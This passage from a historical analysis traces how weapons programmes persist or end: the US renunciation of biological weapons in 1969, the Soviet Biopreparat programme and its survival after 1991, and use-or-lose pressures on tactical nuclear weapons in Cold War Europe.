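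Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, a committee under a State Department official, Ronald Spiers, was responsible for it. The group needed the Pentagon's views, which were slow to arrive. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official list of the surviving documents, includes memoranda about the delay from Spiers and Kissinger's staff. Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. The Pentagon eventually produced two contradictory papers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, wanted to keep the weapons, while Laird's civilian staff wanted only defensive research.

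In August, while the departments were still arguing, the government stopped replacing old stock until the review was over. A programme under review can normally carry on until someone decides against it, which gives its defenders a reason to delay. With replacement stopped, however, the American arsenal grew weaker every month that passed without a decision.

Senior officials discussed the committee's draft for 90 minutes on 30 October and asked for seven changes, including a clearer line between offensive and defensive research. The committee finished its revised report on 10 November. A week later Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum with four options, reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014). Nixon could keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons, keep only the incapacitating ones, give up the weapons but keep both offensive and defensive research, or keep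 only defensive research. Kissinger and every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option.

The National Security Council met for an hour and three-quarters on 18 November. Nixon opened by calling the matter a "difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". On 25 November he announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating. The Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which Kissinger signed the same day, limited the programme to defensive research and any offensive research that defence required. It also required Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks.

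### The case for keeping the weapons

Supporters of a biological arsenal argued that keeping the option of using these weapons would cost very little more, because the United States had already paid for the laboratories and the plant. They also argued that an American capability would help deter an enemy from using germs first, and that a decision to disarm would be slow to reverse. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, starting again without a production plant would take two to three years, longer than any warning the country was likely to get.

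Supporters of keeping biological weapons made a separate argument for incapacitating agents, which commanders might use before an amphibious landing or to capture a position with fewer deaths than shells and bombs would cause. The chemical incapacitant in stock, known as BZ, was too slow and unpredictable to be much use, so the biological agents were the country's only effective incapacitants.

The other agencies had the stronger argument on deterrence. A germ attack might look like a natural outbreak for days, and investigators might never find out who was responsible. If the United States retaliated with germs, they would take more days to make anyone ill, and the enemy could take precautions in the meantime. The National Security Council staff concluded that such retaliation would probably achieve no military objective. The United States could already threaten much faster and more certain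 punishment with nuclear weapons.

The point about rebuilding is harder to dismiss, because it applies to almost any capability. A government that keeps a weapon can still give it up next year, but rebuilding it would take longer, so a cautious official will tend to keep it. But keeping a weapon as a precaution makes sense only if the government would be willing to use it. If the United States would not answer a germ attack with germs, the two to three years needed to rebuild did not matter much. Continued research on defence would also reduce the risk of being surprised by an enemy's discovery.

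The low price of biological weapons was used as an argument both for and against them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, recalls visiting Fort Detrick in 1963 in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. A colonel showed him a building for growing anthrax and explained that the spores would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson concluded that this was the best reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it would lose by showing the world a cheap way to kill as many people. When Kissinger, a friend from Harvard, went to the White House in 1969, Meselson began sending him papers on the subject.

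The staff also disputed the idea that the existing programme was cheap. It had eight spray tanks and no missile, which was not enough to fight a biological war. A full capability would have required expanding the programme, which the staff considered politically unacceptable. This put the Joint Chiefs in an awkward position, because the programme they were defending was worth keeping only if it grew.

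### Why the programme's momentum failed

The biological programme had people whose careers depended on it, but most of them worked for the Chemical Corps, a small branch of the Army that did not have much to offer the rest of the armed forces. Pilots did not need biological weapons to justify their aircraft, and infantry commanders had little use for a weapon that took days to work.

The Chemical Corps also had few ways to reach the president. Laird had asked for the views of every interested part of his department, but he also wanted his officials to consult him as they drafted papers on the main questions. The Army Staff, the headquarters that would normally have spoken for the corps, was largely shut out of the review. That left the Joint Chiefs to speak for it, and they had other interests to protect. At the meeting of 18 November their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, began by arguing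 for a "modest deterrent capability" in chemical weapons. The State Department describes the meeting as a whole as focused on chemical warfare.

The renunciation was probably possible only because biological weapons had a small constituency, but this does not fully explain it. The same corps ran the chemical weapons programme and the same review examined it, yet the United States kept its chemical weapons. It had about 30,000 tons of chemical agent, and the weapons had supporters who did not depend on them for a living, because the generals had a use for them. Nerve gas works in minutes and would force an attacker to fight in the same masks and heavy clothing as the defenders. American intelligence also believed that Soviet forces had chemical weapons and detailed plans to use them, whereas it knew little about Soviet biological weapons.

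The biological programme's small budget also made it easier to give up. The chemical programme's proposed budget was $172 million, nearly five times as large, although a third of that was for tear gas and the equipment to fire it. The Joint Chiefs gave the low cost of biological weapons as a reason to keep them, but it also meant that few factories, towns or members of Congress would suffer if the programme ended.

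Finally, the government found civilian uses for some of the facilities it closed. In July 1970 Laird reported that the Pentagon would no longer need the laboratories at Fort Detrick or the plant at Pine Bluff, and that it planned to transfer them to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. Defensive research would continue on about $10 million a year, half its previous funding. Microbiologists can move to public health research more easily than missile crews can find a civilian use for their missiles. It is hard to say how far the plan softened resistance, since it came after the president had decided.

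### What the renunciation protected

Giving up biological weapons also helped the government keep chemical agents it valued more. Nixon's order retained chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, and left the stocks in West Germany in place. It extended the promise of no first use to incapacitating chemicals, which the army could not yet use effectively. The promise did not cover tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

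Laird had made this easier by insisting that officials stop using the term "CBW", the usual abbreviation for chemical and biological warfare. As long as the two shared a category, revulsion at germ weapons also counted against nerve gas. Nixon's order abolished the term in its first paragraph and replaced it with "the chemical warfare program" and "the biological research program", the second of which did not mention a weapon.

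Whether Nixon intended a trade is less certain. In Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker suggests that he may have wanted to deflect criticism over Vietnam while leaving room to modernise the chemical arsenal, which mattered more to the Pentagon. The order is consistent with that reading, as is the advice of his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, who had urged him to publicise a renunciation widely to overcome public cynicism. Nixon was also pleased to have achieved something that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not, according to the diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, which Wampler quotes. The renunciation was still real, but the Joint Chiefs lost a weapon they cared little about and kept the ones they cared about more.

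### The scientists turn to toxins

Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins. Toxins are poisons made by living things, so they could count either as biological weapons, which he had just renounced, or as chemical weapons, which he had kept. Scientists at Fort Detrick, who had lost their main task, rewrote their research proposals around toxins, the nearest work that the order still seemed to permit.

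The toxin programme was modest. A memorandum to Kissinger in December 1969 listed 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal toxin, and very small research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs considered only the staphylococcal toxin worth further work, but they wanted to keep the right to develop and stockpile toxins of any origin because, according to Meselson, they disliked the precedent of giving anything up.

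Kissinger ordered another review on 31 December, which gave Nixon three choices. The Joint Chiefs wanted to allow all toxins, the State Department wanted to renounce them all, and Laird wanted to allow only those that chemists could make without living organisms. The United States did not yet know how to make toxins that way, and the Pentagon's memorandum of 12 February 1970 implied a research programme to find out. A decision to disarm could thus have led to work on a new method of making the weapon.

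Later that month Nixon renounced all toxins, however they were made, and limited research on them to defence. According to Meselson, Kissinger had recommended Laird's position, but a passage about presidential credibility in one of Meselson's papers changed the president's mind. It quoted a newspaper editorial whose writer asked how a president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". (Nixon had in fact renounced only the first use of nerve gas.) Meselson was not in the room. He was repeating what Kissinger had told him, in an interview he gave at 94, and may have overstated his own part in the decision. His explanation is still plausible, because Nixon had received much praise in November and a toxin programme at Fort Detrick would have put it at risk.

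### The toxin the CIA kept

The army destroyed its stocks over the next three years. An official told the Senate's Church Committee in 1975 that the Pentagon had ordered six laboratories at Fort Detrick in January 1970 to list all their biological agents and munitions, and had later told them to include toxins. The committee was investigating the CIA, which had worked with Fort Detrick since 1952 on poisons for covert operations, including assassinations. The committee's first public hearings, published as *Intelligence Activities* (1975), concerned a stock that had not been destroyed.

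According to the CIA, staff who knew about the project believed that the army had destroyed the CIA's material along with its own, but they could find no record of the destruction. Investigators who searched the agency's laboratory storage found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge of the stock in 1970, had moved it from Fort Detrick to a CIA storeroom in Washington. He told the Church Committee that he had accepted 5 grams of shellfish toxin and that nobody had told him of an instruction to destroy the agency's stock.

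Richard Helms, then the director of the CIA, should have passed the order to Gordon through the head of technical services. But counsel for the Church Committee reminded a later witness that Helms had testified the order was too secret to show to lower-level employees, even those who worked on biological warfare. According to the WPA Film Library's *NPACT coverage of Church Committee Hearings* (1975), Gordon also thought the ban did not apply to the CIA, while Helms thought it did.

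Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported a more human reason for keeping the toxin. It had taken so much shellfish and labour to produce that some people "simply couldn't bear to see the stuff destroyed". No large budget or organisation was at stake, so this is a nearly pure case of the pressure to keep a capability. Helms called the episode "an aberration". Wampler writes that the agency also held anthrax, smallpox and other agents, but the evidence he cites for the anthrax is an inventory, which is weaker proof than finding the material itself. Even the smaller stockpile had consequences abroad, because such revelations gave Soviet officials a reason to doubt that the United States had disarmed.

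The army's programme had a budget, buildings and a production plant that the Pentagon could list and close. But one person who had not received the order could keep a few grams of toxin in a freezer. A capability this small may have few defenders, but it can survive without them as long as nobody notices it.

### Whether the United States gave up only a useless weapon

A sceptic can accept all this and still think the case proves little. On this view, the United States gave up biological weapons because they did not work, and any organisation eventually discards equipment that does not work. Nixon's explanation supports this reading, since he described the weapons as unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable.

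The army's trials suggest that its biological weapons programme had just begun to succeed when it ended. In 1964 aircraft released clouds of live bacteria over the Pacific on 20 nights, upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys. Issues in Science and Technology reports that the largest cloud was 32 miles long and travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious, enough to cover a whole city. A steady sea breeze at night is close to ideal for such an attack, and the weapons would have been less effective over hills or in sunlight. But Tucker judges that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions. He adds that the agents in the arsenal did not spread from person to person, so Nixon's warning about global epidemics did not apply to them.

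The weapons could kill or disable large numbers of people. They were useless only in the sense that a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained almost nothing from another way to do that. Meselson's argument also assumes that the weapons worked, because nobody needs to worry about other countries copying a weapon that fails.

Low military value does not end a programme by itself either. Biological weapons had been slow and hard to aim since the 1940s, and the United States had nuclear weapons throughout, yet the programme continued after the war because of what Tucker calls "bureaucratic momentum" and because of fear of covert attack. In the 1969 review, the Joint Chiefs defended other weapons of doubtful value too. They wanted to keep 13,000 tons of First World War mustard agent, which Laird proposed to destroy, until something better was available. The difference by 1969 was that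 critics had made the weapons a political liability and a secretary of defense wanted them reviewed.

The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, so the decision is weak evidence that a government would give up a weapon it relied on. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that momentum will preserve any large programme regardless of its value. Having nuclear weapons as a substitute made the choice easier but not inevitable. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and it enlarged its biological programme despite signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

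## How a weapons programme keeps itself going: the Soviet biological programme

By the late 1960s the Soviet biological weapons programme was about forty years old and had stopped making progress, and some officers wanted to close it. But at the end of 1971, two years after Nixon renounced biological weapons, the Soviet leadership approved an enormous expansion, and parts of the programme outlived the Soviet Union.

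Historians have only indirect evidence about that decision. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that the documents are still secret. Most of the testimony comes from scientists in the programme's civilian branch, who lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made such decisions. Accounts of motives around 1970 are therefore partly inference. The evidence for the programme's last years is better, because researchers obtained Communist Party Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992.

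### A programme in decline

The Red Army began working on biological weapons after a series of wars in which disease had caused Russia more casualties than weapons had. Typhus alone infected 20 to 30 million people on Soviet territory between 1918 and 1922 and killed about a tenth of them. In 1928 Yakov Fishman, who ran the army's chemical agency, reported that a small laboratory in Moscow had shown germ warfare to be feasible. He then assessed how the army might use bacteria in shells, bombs and sabotage, and a secret decree that year ordered work on both attack and defence. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, no other country had such a programme at the time, so the Soviet programme did not begin as a response to an enemy's.

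During the Second World War the scientists worked mainly on vaccines. They returned to weapons work in the late 1940s, after Soviet troops captured staff of Unit 731, Japan's biological warfare unit in Manchuria, and the Soviet government learned of the American, British and Canadian programmes. By the early 1970s they had turned nine agents into weapons, including smallpox, plague and anthrax.

By the late 1960s the Soviet biological programme was so unproductive that the military command considered ending it, as recalled by Igor Domaradskij, who worked in the programme after it was enlarged. Zilinskas thinks this was probably because most senior officers had come to believe that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and because Soviet biology was weak. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and until 1964 biologists could not openly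 teach or practise it. In August 1967 the Soviet leadership reviewed the American programme, which was still active, and called for preparations to match it, but the Soviet programme continued to stagnate.

The programme had gained surprisingly little momentum in forty years. It had few staff, and none of the ministries that built Soviet weapons was involved in modern biotechnology. Like the US Army's Chemical Corps, it had few supporters and a weapon that the rest of the armed forces could do without. But it had a directorate, several institutes and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea, which made it a good base for anyone who wanted to build a larger programme.

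### The scientist and the general

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist, became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country. Biologists in the West were learning to move genes from one organism to another, and Soviet laboratories were far behind. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that the only quick way to get money for this research was to promote its military uses.

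Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The remark may be apocryphal, but the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed for their 2012 history of the programme agreed almost unanimously that he had done most to win over the leadership. Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected to Britain in 1989, said that Ovchinnikov had written to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to propose a biological programme modelled on the Soviet nuclear one. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum and was repeating what friends at the Academy had told him. In *Book Review*, an assessment of the 2012 history, Carus (2014) accepts the general picture of biologists using the army's interest to revive a field that politics had ruined.

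Several of the scientists added that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons. They said he wanted political power, and money to hand out to scientists he favoured. If they were right, the premise that a capability creates its own dependants is incomplete, because here people who already wanted the budget promoted the capability to get it.

General Yefim Smirnov had a more familiar motive, which was to defend his own directorate. An army doctor, he had run the General Staff's biological directorate since the 1950s, and Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare". By the late 1960s some of his colleagues were complaining that the directorate solved no problems, and Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Genetic engineering let Smirnov blame the poor results on old methods and promise better results from new ones. The General Staff replaced his directorate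 with another, the 15th, to run the enlarged programme, and Smirnov headed it until he retired in 1985.

Ovchinnikov needed Smirnov, a general, to argue for him before the General Staff, which had the final say on new weapons. Smirnov needed Ovchinnikov, a scientist who could explain the new biology and had impressed Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader.

### Why Moscow did not believe the American renunciation

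The expansion was easier to justify because many Soviet officials believed or said that the United States was secretly doing the same thing. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres. He complained that the visit had been superficial. Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings by the KGB, the security service, which told them that American work on biological weapons continued and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism.

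Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme had closed. But the GRU, the military intelligence service, habitually sent the General Staff greatly exaggerated figures on American forces, which the generals used to get money from the Politburo for projects they favoured. The generals could use open publications in the same way. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college printed an article on the possibility of "ethnic weapons", agents that would harm some populations more than others. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers probably assumed the same of the American one.

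Soviet officials usually claimed that the United States had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. This was nearly impossible to disprove, because the United States had thousands of civilian biology laboratories and no visitor could inspect them all. The Soviet Union was about to do something very similar itself.

American agencies made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a deception campaign to mislead Soviet intelligence about chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the United States was continuing a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

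Accounts differ on whether the deception campaign affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 book, reports that the campaign may have reinforced an existing belief that the American programme had never ended, and that this belief gave the Soviet programme impetus. Leitenberg, who co-wrote the book, told Congress in 2014 that the campaign had not affected the decision. He based this on interviews with former officials and senior scientists, and noted that the Central Committee papers never mention the deception.

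The lack of any mention in those papers is weak evidence, since they begin fifteen years after the decision. The timing fits the other view, because the messages reached Moscow while the leadership was still deciding. But Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work, and the programme continued for twenty years anyway. The false messages probably added one more argument to the several that Smirnov's side already had, though they may have swayed a doubter on the General Staff.

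### Who could have objected

In Washington a secretary of defense had asked for a review, and the State Department and other agencies outside the Pentagon could argue for disarmament. Few people in Moscow knew that the Soviet biological programme existed. It had a higher classification than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, after it and the United States had removed a ban on research and a system of inspections from a British draft. Very few officers or officials held the special clearance needed to know about the programme, and even some of the bodies that normally took part in decisions on new weapons had no say. In the early 1990s American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners for a two-volume study of Soviet military strategy, and neither "biology" nor "biological" appears in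 it.

The Politburo could have questioned the programme, but under Brezhnev it left military matters to the military. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner, recalled that Brezhnev was so nervous in exercises that he trembled when he had to decide about nuclear weapons. Brezhnev let the defence minister decide what forces the country needed. Once Brezhnev had made it known that he favoured modern biotechnology, officials understood that "there is an opinion", a phrase that meant they should carry out the policy without debate. As a result, the people best placed to judge whether the weapons were worth having were mostly people who gained from the programme.

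Another possible explanation is that Soviet generals wanted genetically engineered weapons for strategic reasons, without any lobbying from scientists. Around 1970 the General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in missiles and other strategic weapons. It also worried about China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Soviet planners habitually copied new American technology, and Brezhnev told the Politburo in 1971 that large military programmes would continue while relations with the West improved.

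Strategy helps explain why the General Staff was willing to listen, but it explains less well why the staff chose biological weapons in particular. A few years earlier, senior officers had been thinking of giving them up, when the main enemy was the same and the nuclear arsenal was growing. Since then, fighting had broken out with China, but new science and advocates for it had also appeared. Most of the surviving testimony is about the advocates.

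### Biopreparat

A top secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat, the organisation that ran the civilian side of the enlarged programme. Biopreparat took its orders from the 15th Directorate, though officially it belonged to the industry that made medicines, food supplements and protein for animal feed. The cover worked because the industry was real and used much of the same equipment as weapons work. A second order, issued in 1974, paid for biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, including the civilian research that Ovchinnikov wanted.

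Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme. The others belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and institutes of the Academy of Sciences helped with the research. According to Leitenberg, the four parts together had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, as well as the test site in the Aral Sea. Estimates of the total staff come largely from former insiders and run to tens of thousands. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them.

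At least seven or eight plants were kept mainly for mobilisation. If the leadership expected a major war with the United States, it could order them to start production, and within a year they could have been making agents by the thousands of tons. Since biological agents decay in storage, such plants may be more useful to an army than a large stockpile. They gave the Soviet Union a latent capability much larger than its stocks, and the staff who maintained them had work for as long as war remained possible.

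The research became steadily more ambitious. Scientists tried to alter the surfaces of microbes so that they could not be identified by standard tests, and spent years trying to combine the genes of different viruses. In a project called Hunter, they worked on bacteria with a virus inside, so that treating the patient with an antibiotic would kill the bacteria and release the virus.

Little of this reached the army. Leitenberg reports that in 1990 the stockpile still consisted of ordinary, genetically unmodified strains. Two decades of expansion had given biologists institutes and careers but had barely changed the kinds of germs in the arsenal. This was partly because the work was hard. Carus notes that living organisms often gain or lose properties unexpectedly, which makes them poor material for a weapon that has to be predictable. Still, such a record would have been hard to justify if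 the programme had served only the army's needs, yet it received orders to expand again in 1981 and 1985. The current director of Ovchinnikov's old institute still praises those orders as a generously funded, "well-conceived effort" for the country's biological security.

### Leaders who tried to close it

Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in 1985, and by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing the programme under the heading "Special Problems". The proposal was to destroy the stocks, which were the most incriminating evidence, and keep everything else, including the institutes and the mobilisation plants. Even so, the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

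Pasechnik defected that October and told British and American officials what he knew. In March 1990 the two governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 President George H. W. Bush, British prime ministers, their foreign ministers and other officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although the Politburo papers leave no doubt that he knew about it.

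There is no sign that Gorbachev ever gave a firm order to close the programme, so its survival does not show that the organisation defied him. Soviet officers habitually lied to him, and in those months he was also dealing with German reunification, food shortages and republics that wanted independence. He had moved closer to the hardliners and may have thought that a fight with the military over biological weapons was not worth it. Years of lying had also made the programme harder to stop, because closing it openly would have meant admitting that his country had been violating a treaty since 1975.

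Boris Yeltsin's attempt to end the programme is better evidence of momentum. In early 1992, under American pressure, he admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. He issued a decree to end it and promised to dismiss the officers in charge. The officers kept their posts, and according to Zilinskas the defence ministry secretly kept its institutes running. That September, after further defections, the United States and Britain said the programme was continuing. Russia then signed an agreement to open its military biological facilities to visitors, but its negotiators dragged out talks over the details from 1993 until both sides gave up in 1996.

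Leitenberg puts much of the blame on Yeltsin, who he says was uninterested and believed a decree would be enough. One instruction from Truman had stopped the atomic bombing of Japan in August 1945, but it only required officers to wait. Yeltsin's decree required officers to dismantle their own institutes and show foreigners the evidence, and he did not check that they did. Even weak institutional momentum may keep a programme going if nobody keeps working to stop it.

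The United States and the European Union paid to convert the programme's civilian branch, the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities, to ordinary research and commercial work, and got access to the sites in return. Leitenberg judges that the conversion succeeded and that almost no weapons knowledge leaked to other countries. Many of these biologists had joined the weapons programme because it funded biology, and they were willing to leave when someone else offered funding. The military institutes had no comparable civilian work to turn to, and the defence ministry never let the foreigners in.

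### The laboratories that are still closed

Three military biological institutes remain shut to outsiders. In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that there was no way of knowing whether they still did offensive work. But the U.S. State Department (2025) assessed that Russia maintains an offensive programme in violation of the treaty, and had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. It pointed to costly renovations, still going on in 2024, at the institute in Sergiyev Posad near Moscow, where Soviet scientists had turned viruses into weapons. New laboratories could serve a defensive programme as well as an offensive one, and the department did not publish the intelligence behind its conclusion.

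The American intelligence agencies were more cautious about Russia's present arsenal in their annual threat assessment for 2026. According to Akiva's *What To Know About Russia's Anti-Plague Institute Suspected Of Plague Leak*, they concluded that Russia probably still has the knowledge and ability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins, and that Russian scientists continue to develop new chemical and biological warfare capabilities. In September 2026, RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* linked a closed scientific facility on an island to an institute accused of developing such weapons for the Russian military.

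Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has officially maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, and has made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. Russian officials still accuse the United States of hiding military work in civilian laboratories. Zilinskas notes that this accusation, that weapons work was moved to universities and companies, has stayed the same since the 1970s. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports a Russian defence ministry statement that newly released American papers support its allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. In 2012 Putin wrote that future weapons would include "genetic" ones, and some Russian commentators supported the idea on the grounds that the Americans were already developing them.

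### Whether the programme made use more likely

No one has established that the Soviet programme used biological weapons in war. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it may seem, because after 1945 the Soviet Union never fought the kind of war its scientists thought the weapons were meant for.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked all of the scientists how the army intended to use the weapons, but none had the clearance to know, so they could only guess. Some had heard from military colleagues that after a nuclear war with the United States, smallpox or plague might kill the survivors and stop the enemy from recovering faster than the Soviet Union. They had also heard that in a more limited war, germs might disable the defenders of ports and airfields without damaging the buildings. Many of the scientists thought the target was China, because its population was so large that nuclear weapons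 might not be enough.

The weapons that researchers have identified do not fit all of these ideas. Leitenberg describes small bombs that aircraft would scatter over a target and sprayers for medium bombers. Neither could reach the United States, apart from Alaska, so a germ attack on American survivors would have required a long-range missile.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile with a biological warhead, and his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) describes preparations to arm SS-18 missiles with agents such as anthrax and plague. Leitenberg found no evidence that such a warhead ever existed, and the 2012 history concludes that nobody completed or tested one for the SS-18. Alibek was much more senior than most of the witnesses, but the military kept even Biopreparat's managers out of its high-level decisions.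 The archives that might settle the matter are closed, and Carus finds it hard to believe that so large a programme produced only two ways of delivering its agents. Perhaps officers discussed or began work on a missile warhead, and Alibek took their plans for a finished weapon. The present evidence does not justify counting such a warhead as part of the arsenal.

Secrecy also ruled out deterrence, the most peaceful reason for having the weapons. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the defence commissar, had publicly declared that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and bacteria against an aggressor that used them first. The leadership thought this a serious indiscretion, but such a threat might at least have deterred an enemy. After 1972 the Soviet Union could not make the threat without admitting that it had broken the treaty. A weapon that the enemy does not know about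 may still be useful as a surprise in war or as insurance, but it cannot deter. The programme's momentum had therefore preserved a weapon whose remaining military value depended on using it. However, the Soviet Union does not seem to have developed biological weapons for the battlefield, so front-line commanders had no germ shells that they might have felt pressed to fire before being overrun.

The programme nevertheless killed people in peacetime. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), in the Urals, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages. At least 64 people died. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* notes that Moscow had begun to offer a few more details by 1990. Yeltsin eventually acknowledged that military activity had caused the outbreak.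 Western scientists who investigated found that the victims were concentrated along a line downwind of the plant, which contaminated meat would not explain.

Secrecy makes accidents harder to investigate, even when they may have nothing to do with weapons. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the World Health Organization was seeking answers about a researcher at a civilian anti-plague institute in Irkutsk who had died of pneumonia. Russian officials denied that it was plague and said they did not know the cause.

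Accidents in the programme had killed people before Sverdlovsk. In 1937 a scientist developing a plague vaccine unknowingly infected himself, travelled to Moscow to report on his work and infected two other people. All three died, and the authorities moved his institute to an island in a lake. In the early 1970s smallpox virus from an open-air test in the Aral Sea infected a scientist on a passing research ship, and the resulting outbreak in the ship's home port killed several people. After Sverdlovsk the military closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and two years later the leadership ordered the programme's next expansion.

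## Weapons that may be lost if they are not used: tactical nuclear arms

During the Cold War, the Soviet and American armies kept short-range nuclear weapons near the front in Europe. An enemy advance could have reached some of them within hours, and they became the standard example of use-or-lose pressure.

### When the fear of loss favours use

Suppose a government can either use a weapon now or wait. Using it brings a gain V at a cost C, so using it is worth V − C. If the government waits, there is a chance p that it loses the weapon. Still having the weapon afterwards is worth W. Losing it does harm L, for example by leaving troops undefended or giving the enemy a warhead. On average, waiting is worth (1 − p)W − pL, so use is the better choice when

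V − C > (1 − p)W − pL

or, rearranged, when p > (W + C − V) / (W + L).

The following numbers are invented for illustration, with V = 10 and W = 6 throughout.

| Cost of use (C) | Harm of loss (L) | Worth of using now | Worth of waiting if loss is certain | Use is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | p is above 2/3 |
| 12 | 0 | −2 | 0 | never |
| 12 | 5 | −2 | −5 | p is above 8/11 |

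If using the weapon would do a government 8 units of harm, the government should use it when the chance of losing it is high enough. If the harm rises to 12, perhaps because the enemy would retaliate, the government should not use the weapon even if it is certain to lose it, unless the loss would itself do serious harm. The risk of losing a weapon can therefore push its owner to use it only if losing it would be worse than using it.

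The inequality leaves out some of the owner's options. A government that fears losing a weapon can often move it back, lock it or have its crew destroy it, and any of these may be better than either firing or losing it.

It also treats the owner as one person. A nuclear war harms whole countries, while the loss of a missile battery hurts its crew most. A president might put C at 12 and L at 0, while an officer about to be overrun might put L at 5 or more. The officer would then feel strong pressure to use the weapon and the president would feel none, so it matters a great deal who can give the order.

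### Thousands of warheads near the front

The United States began sending tactical nuclear weapons to Europe in the 1950s and had about 7,000 there by around 1970. The main reason, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, was to offset the Soviet bloc's assumed superiority in conventional forces. American planners wanted to be able to strike staging areas and command posts in a limited nuclear war. Soviet planners expected any nuclear use to lead to all-out war and meant to fire their tactical weapons along with all their other weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons* (2021) notes that each side still had thousands of tactical weapons with its forces at the end of the 1980s.

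Many of these weapons had to be close to the enemy to be useful. The smallest, the Davy Crockett, was a recoilless gun that fired a nuclear warhead no more than about four kilometres. Nuclear artillery shells had ranges of roughly 15 to 30 kilometres. Engineers had to place nuclear mines in mountain passes and under bridges before the attackers arrived, so a government that wanted to use them had to decide early.

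American planning manuals in the 1970s allowed about a day for a request to use nuclear weapons to go from a corps to the president and for the order to come back. A Soviet armoured division might cover the range of a howitzer in less time. NATO commanders therefore had reason to ask for permission before the situation was desperate. Soviet commanders had reason to destroy the batteries as early as they could, which increased the pressure on NATO.

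Some strategists thought this danger was useful. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a country can deter an attack with a threat that leaves something to chance. A Soviet leader who doubted that an American president would risk New York for Hamburg might still have feared that a battle among thousands of warheads would get out of control. On this view, NATO accepted a higher chance of nuclear use in a war to make war less likely. The Soviet Union never attacked, but we cannot tell from that whether the exposed batteries deterred it.

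NATO governments later reduced the pressure to use these weapons before they were lost. In 1962 President John Kennedy ordered permissive action links, locks that open only with a code, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. An officer without the code cannot fire the weapon, and an enemy who captures it gains less. In 1983 NATO decided to withdraw 1,400 warheads from Europe, in addition to 1,000 it had already removed.

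### Eisenhower's advance orders

After Nagasaki, Truman insisted on personally deciding on any further use of the bomb. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, worried that a surprise attack might kill the president or cut him off from his forces, so in May 1957 he approved a policy of predelegation for nuclear weapons. By the end of 1959, the most senior American commanders had written instructions allowing them to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on the United States, or on major American forces abroad, if there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president.

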